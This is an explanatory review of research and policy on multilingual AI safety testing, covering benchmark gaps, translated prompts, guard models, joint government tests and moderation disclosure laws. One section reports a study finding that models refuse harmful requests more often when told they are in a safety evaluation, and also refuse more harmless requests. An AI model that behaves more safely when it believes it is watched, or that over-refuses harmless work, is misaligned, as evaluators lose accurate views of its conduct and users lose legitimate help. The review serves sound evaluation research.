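Developers can't fix safety failures that no test has found. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from a leading group of language-technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and excluded the 28% that did not concern AI safety. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research as English, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state which language they studied.

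The review included only papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts. It probably missed some work on hate speech, where African and Asian languages are better represented, but the imbalance is too large for the missing papers to explain.

Yong and colleagues also show that averages can hide poor results in individual languages. In an earlier test of ten languages, the open model Vicuna gave harmless answers 69% of the time on average but only 18% of the time in Bengali. ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM 2 (86% against 82%) but a worse result in its weakest language (63% against 70%). Yong and colleagues recommend that developers publish the worst result along with the average, which would require no extra testing.

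Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialects and code-mixing, averaging 0.44, and 18 of the 27 accounted for neither. Only five systematically measured whether models or filters wrongly blocked harmless text. Only seven focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ability benchmarks. Researchers therefore already know how to collect native-written data in these languages, but have mostly done so for purposes other than safety testing.

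The scores involve a lot of judgement, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any one benchmark's score. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, only 51% of the scores matched exactly, though 92% were within one point. AfriHate, the African hate-speech dataset, received a zero for measuring false alarms even though it reports how well models recognise neutral tweets.

In the review, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 79 on Singlish, Singapore's mix of English and local languages, but 2 on Tamil, which is also spoken there. In the same review, one type of filter, which blocks text that a model rates as unusual, wrongly stopped 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless code-mixed ones. But a shortage of data doesn't always mean poor results. In one hate-speech competition, the best system for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, had an F1 of 85, compared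 with 81 for the best English system. The organisers credit the quality of the Bodo labels, on which annotators agreed much more often.

### Why translated tests can make models look safer

Most of these benchmarks include prompts translated from English. Translation usually produces formal, standard language, and models that appear safe in formal Indonesian give unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Minangkabau, according to research that Mustafa and Wu cite. Translation can also make a test milder. In one attempt to translate an English and Chinese benchmark, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and altered others. Translated tests also contain only the harms that the original English-language writers thought of, which rarely include the separatist disputes or caste insults that matter in a particular country.

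Poorly translated prompts can also make a confused model look safe. One project had models and people revise its Bengali translations, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12%. Developers can therefore fix much of this problem without starting again from native-written prompts.

However, adding local references does not always make a test harder. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic harmful items with local ones, most of the leading open models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama 3.3 70B also gave harmful answers more often in English (13%) than in translation (5%). The local versions were still useful because they exposed failures that the generic ones missed. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of prompt, about 45% occurred only with the local kind.

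Software produced these local versions by filling gaps in English-based templates, so they don't show what native speakers would have written. UbuntuGuard comes closer because African experts wrote its test questions, though it also relied on machine translation. Oppong and colleagues argue that tests should go beyond both translated prompts and counts of refusals. This matters for requests that look as innocent as the false polling notice.

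### Telling models about the test

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied this in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. They placed one of five short notes before each request, ranging from a plain instruction to be helpful to a statement that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

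| Change from the plain note | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Responses are logged for service quality" | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| "The AI safety team reviews the logs" | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| "This is a formal safety evaluation" | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The table shortens the wording of the notes. The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. It also raised refusals of harmless requests, from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only about one point in English.

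Garg and colleagues conclude that a recognisable test may make models look safer in these languages than they are in ordinary use. That is plausible, but the researchers told the models they were being tested, so the models didn't have to notice it themselves. The note about a safety team may also work as an instruction to be careful, whether or not the model treats the conversation as a test. Few ordinary benchmarks tell the model it is being tested, so the 14.4 points are not an estimate of how much those benchmarks overstate safety. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the study's labels were less reliable in Telugu.

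Testers can remedy this inexpensively by leaving out any mention of evaluation and writing prompts that resemble real messages, which is another reason to use native speakers.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Some governments have begun to test models together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by AI safety institutes and government offices from the European Union and eight countries, including Kenya. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) was first published in February 2025, and both tested models are now far behind the best ones.

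On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of at least one model's answers in this category were acceptable. English scored lower than several other languages on privacy. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the choice of model mattered more than the average gap between languages.

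The AI judge that labelled the same answers disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on less than 5% of the Kiswahili ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Errors of this size are as large as the language gaps the exercise was measuring, so a study that relies on an AI judge could report a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Most of the studies of refusal rely on an AI judge.

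The exercise covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but not elections. It had few annotators per language and mostly ran each test once. Vij and colleagues reasonably present the results as indicative and the shared method as the main achievement. Election authorities could use the same method and have their own staff write questions about registration and polling.

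The leading AI companies have described similar practices through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with weapons and hacking, but much of its advice would suit elections. It recommends that native speakers write the tests and that developers check AI judges separately in each language and publish results by language instead of as one score. Since nobody can fully test thousands of languages, it proposes full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones.

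The brief is advice and does not commit any company to a list of languages. Two months after it appeared, Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, still published a single figure for harmful requests in seven languages. The requests covered a wider range of harms than the brief does, but the figure has the weakness the brief warns against.

### A fairness score for platforms

Platforms could measure their own gaps in the same way. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, propose dividing a filter's F1 score in another language by its score in English, so that 1 means equal performance:

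parity ratio = F1 in the other language ÷ F1 in English

A bad filter can do well on this ratio. In the UbuntuGuard tests, PolyGuard scored 61 in African languages and 58 in English, a ratio of 1.05. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78 and 97, a ratio of 0.80. PolyGuard was fairer by this ratio but much less accurate in both African languages and English. A regulator that set a target for the ratio would also need to set a minimum score, or a company could meet the target by making its English filter worse.

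Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest prioritizing spending on communities that face conflict and depend heavily on a platform, and comparing how often appeals succeed in each language. A low success rate for Amharic appeals could mean the original decisions were right or that nobody read the appeals properly, so someone would still have to check a sample.

### Disclosure rules and voluntary promises

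The EU's Digital Services Act contains the clearest legal duty on languages. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what language skills those moderators have. Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

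This rule requires platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each language but sets no minimum, so a platform with one Bulgarian-language moderator can comply by reporting one. Even so, the disclosures let researchers show how few moderators X had per post in Spanish and Portuguese. Platforms have not fully complied, especially in reporting the accuracy of automated moderation. Reporting staff numbers takes companies little effort because they already know whom they employ. A regulator in Nigeria or Kenya could ask for the same figures for Hausa or Kiswahili.

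The main international promise on AI models is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in India in February 2026. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the signatories' promise of joint work on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages".

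Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* describes this as a clear but non-binding requirement to test models in many languages. The quoted words are looser, because a company could meet them by helping to fund a Telugu dataset, without testing its own chatbot in Telugu or publishing the result. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also calls the commitments voluntary, so no regulator can penalise a company for ignoring them.

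Olofsson (2026) argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that no major jurisdiction goes further. The EU's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to perform equally well in the languages of the people they serve, and South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty don't address the question. Olofsson wants regulators to treat reliability in each relevant language as a safety requirement. That would address the failure directly, but it would require agreed tests in each language, which don't yet exist for most African languages.

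Election rules tend to cover AI-made campaign material rather than how well safeguards work in different languages. Before the Bihar state election in late 2025, India's Election Commission told parties to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove deceptive material from their accounts within three hours. These duties fall on parties, so they don't require platforms to hire people who read Bhojpuri, one of Bihar's main languages. Brazil's ban on chatbots recommending candidates applies to AI companies, but it sets no language standard either.

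### Duties that governments could abuse

Wider moderation duties can also help governments silence their opponents. Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act of 2024 lets a state commission order the removal of statements it considers false. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president. A platform that needs a government's permission to operate may find it easier to remove an opposition post than to defend it.

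Better language tools could make censorship worse. Because platforms neglect Quechua, some of its speakers can avoid moderation, which protects hate speech but can also protect criticism. An accurate Burmese filter would help Facebook find threats against the Rohingya, but it would also make it easier to carry out an order to delete reports about the military.

The strength of the objection depends on what a law requires. A duty to delete false election claims within hours, with fines for missing any, encourages platforms to delete whatever looks doubtful and gives power to whoever decides what is false. The EU's disclosure rule gives officials no say over a particular post, and neither would a duty to publish error rates for both wrongful deletions and missed violations, or to answer appeals in the user's language. These duties could reduce censorship, because they would reveal wrongful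 deletions that nobody currently counts.

Staffing rules involve a trade-off, because moderators who live in a country know its politics, but its police can threaten them. A platform could hire Amharic speakers outside Ethiopia, though they would have less local knowledge. It could also publish every government removal order, with the language of the post, so that journalists and courts could see whether the government was targeting threats or the opposition.
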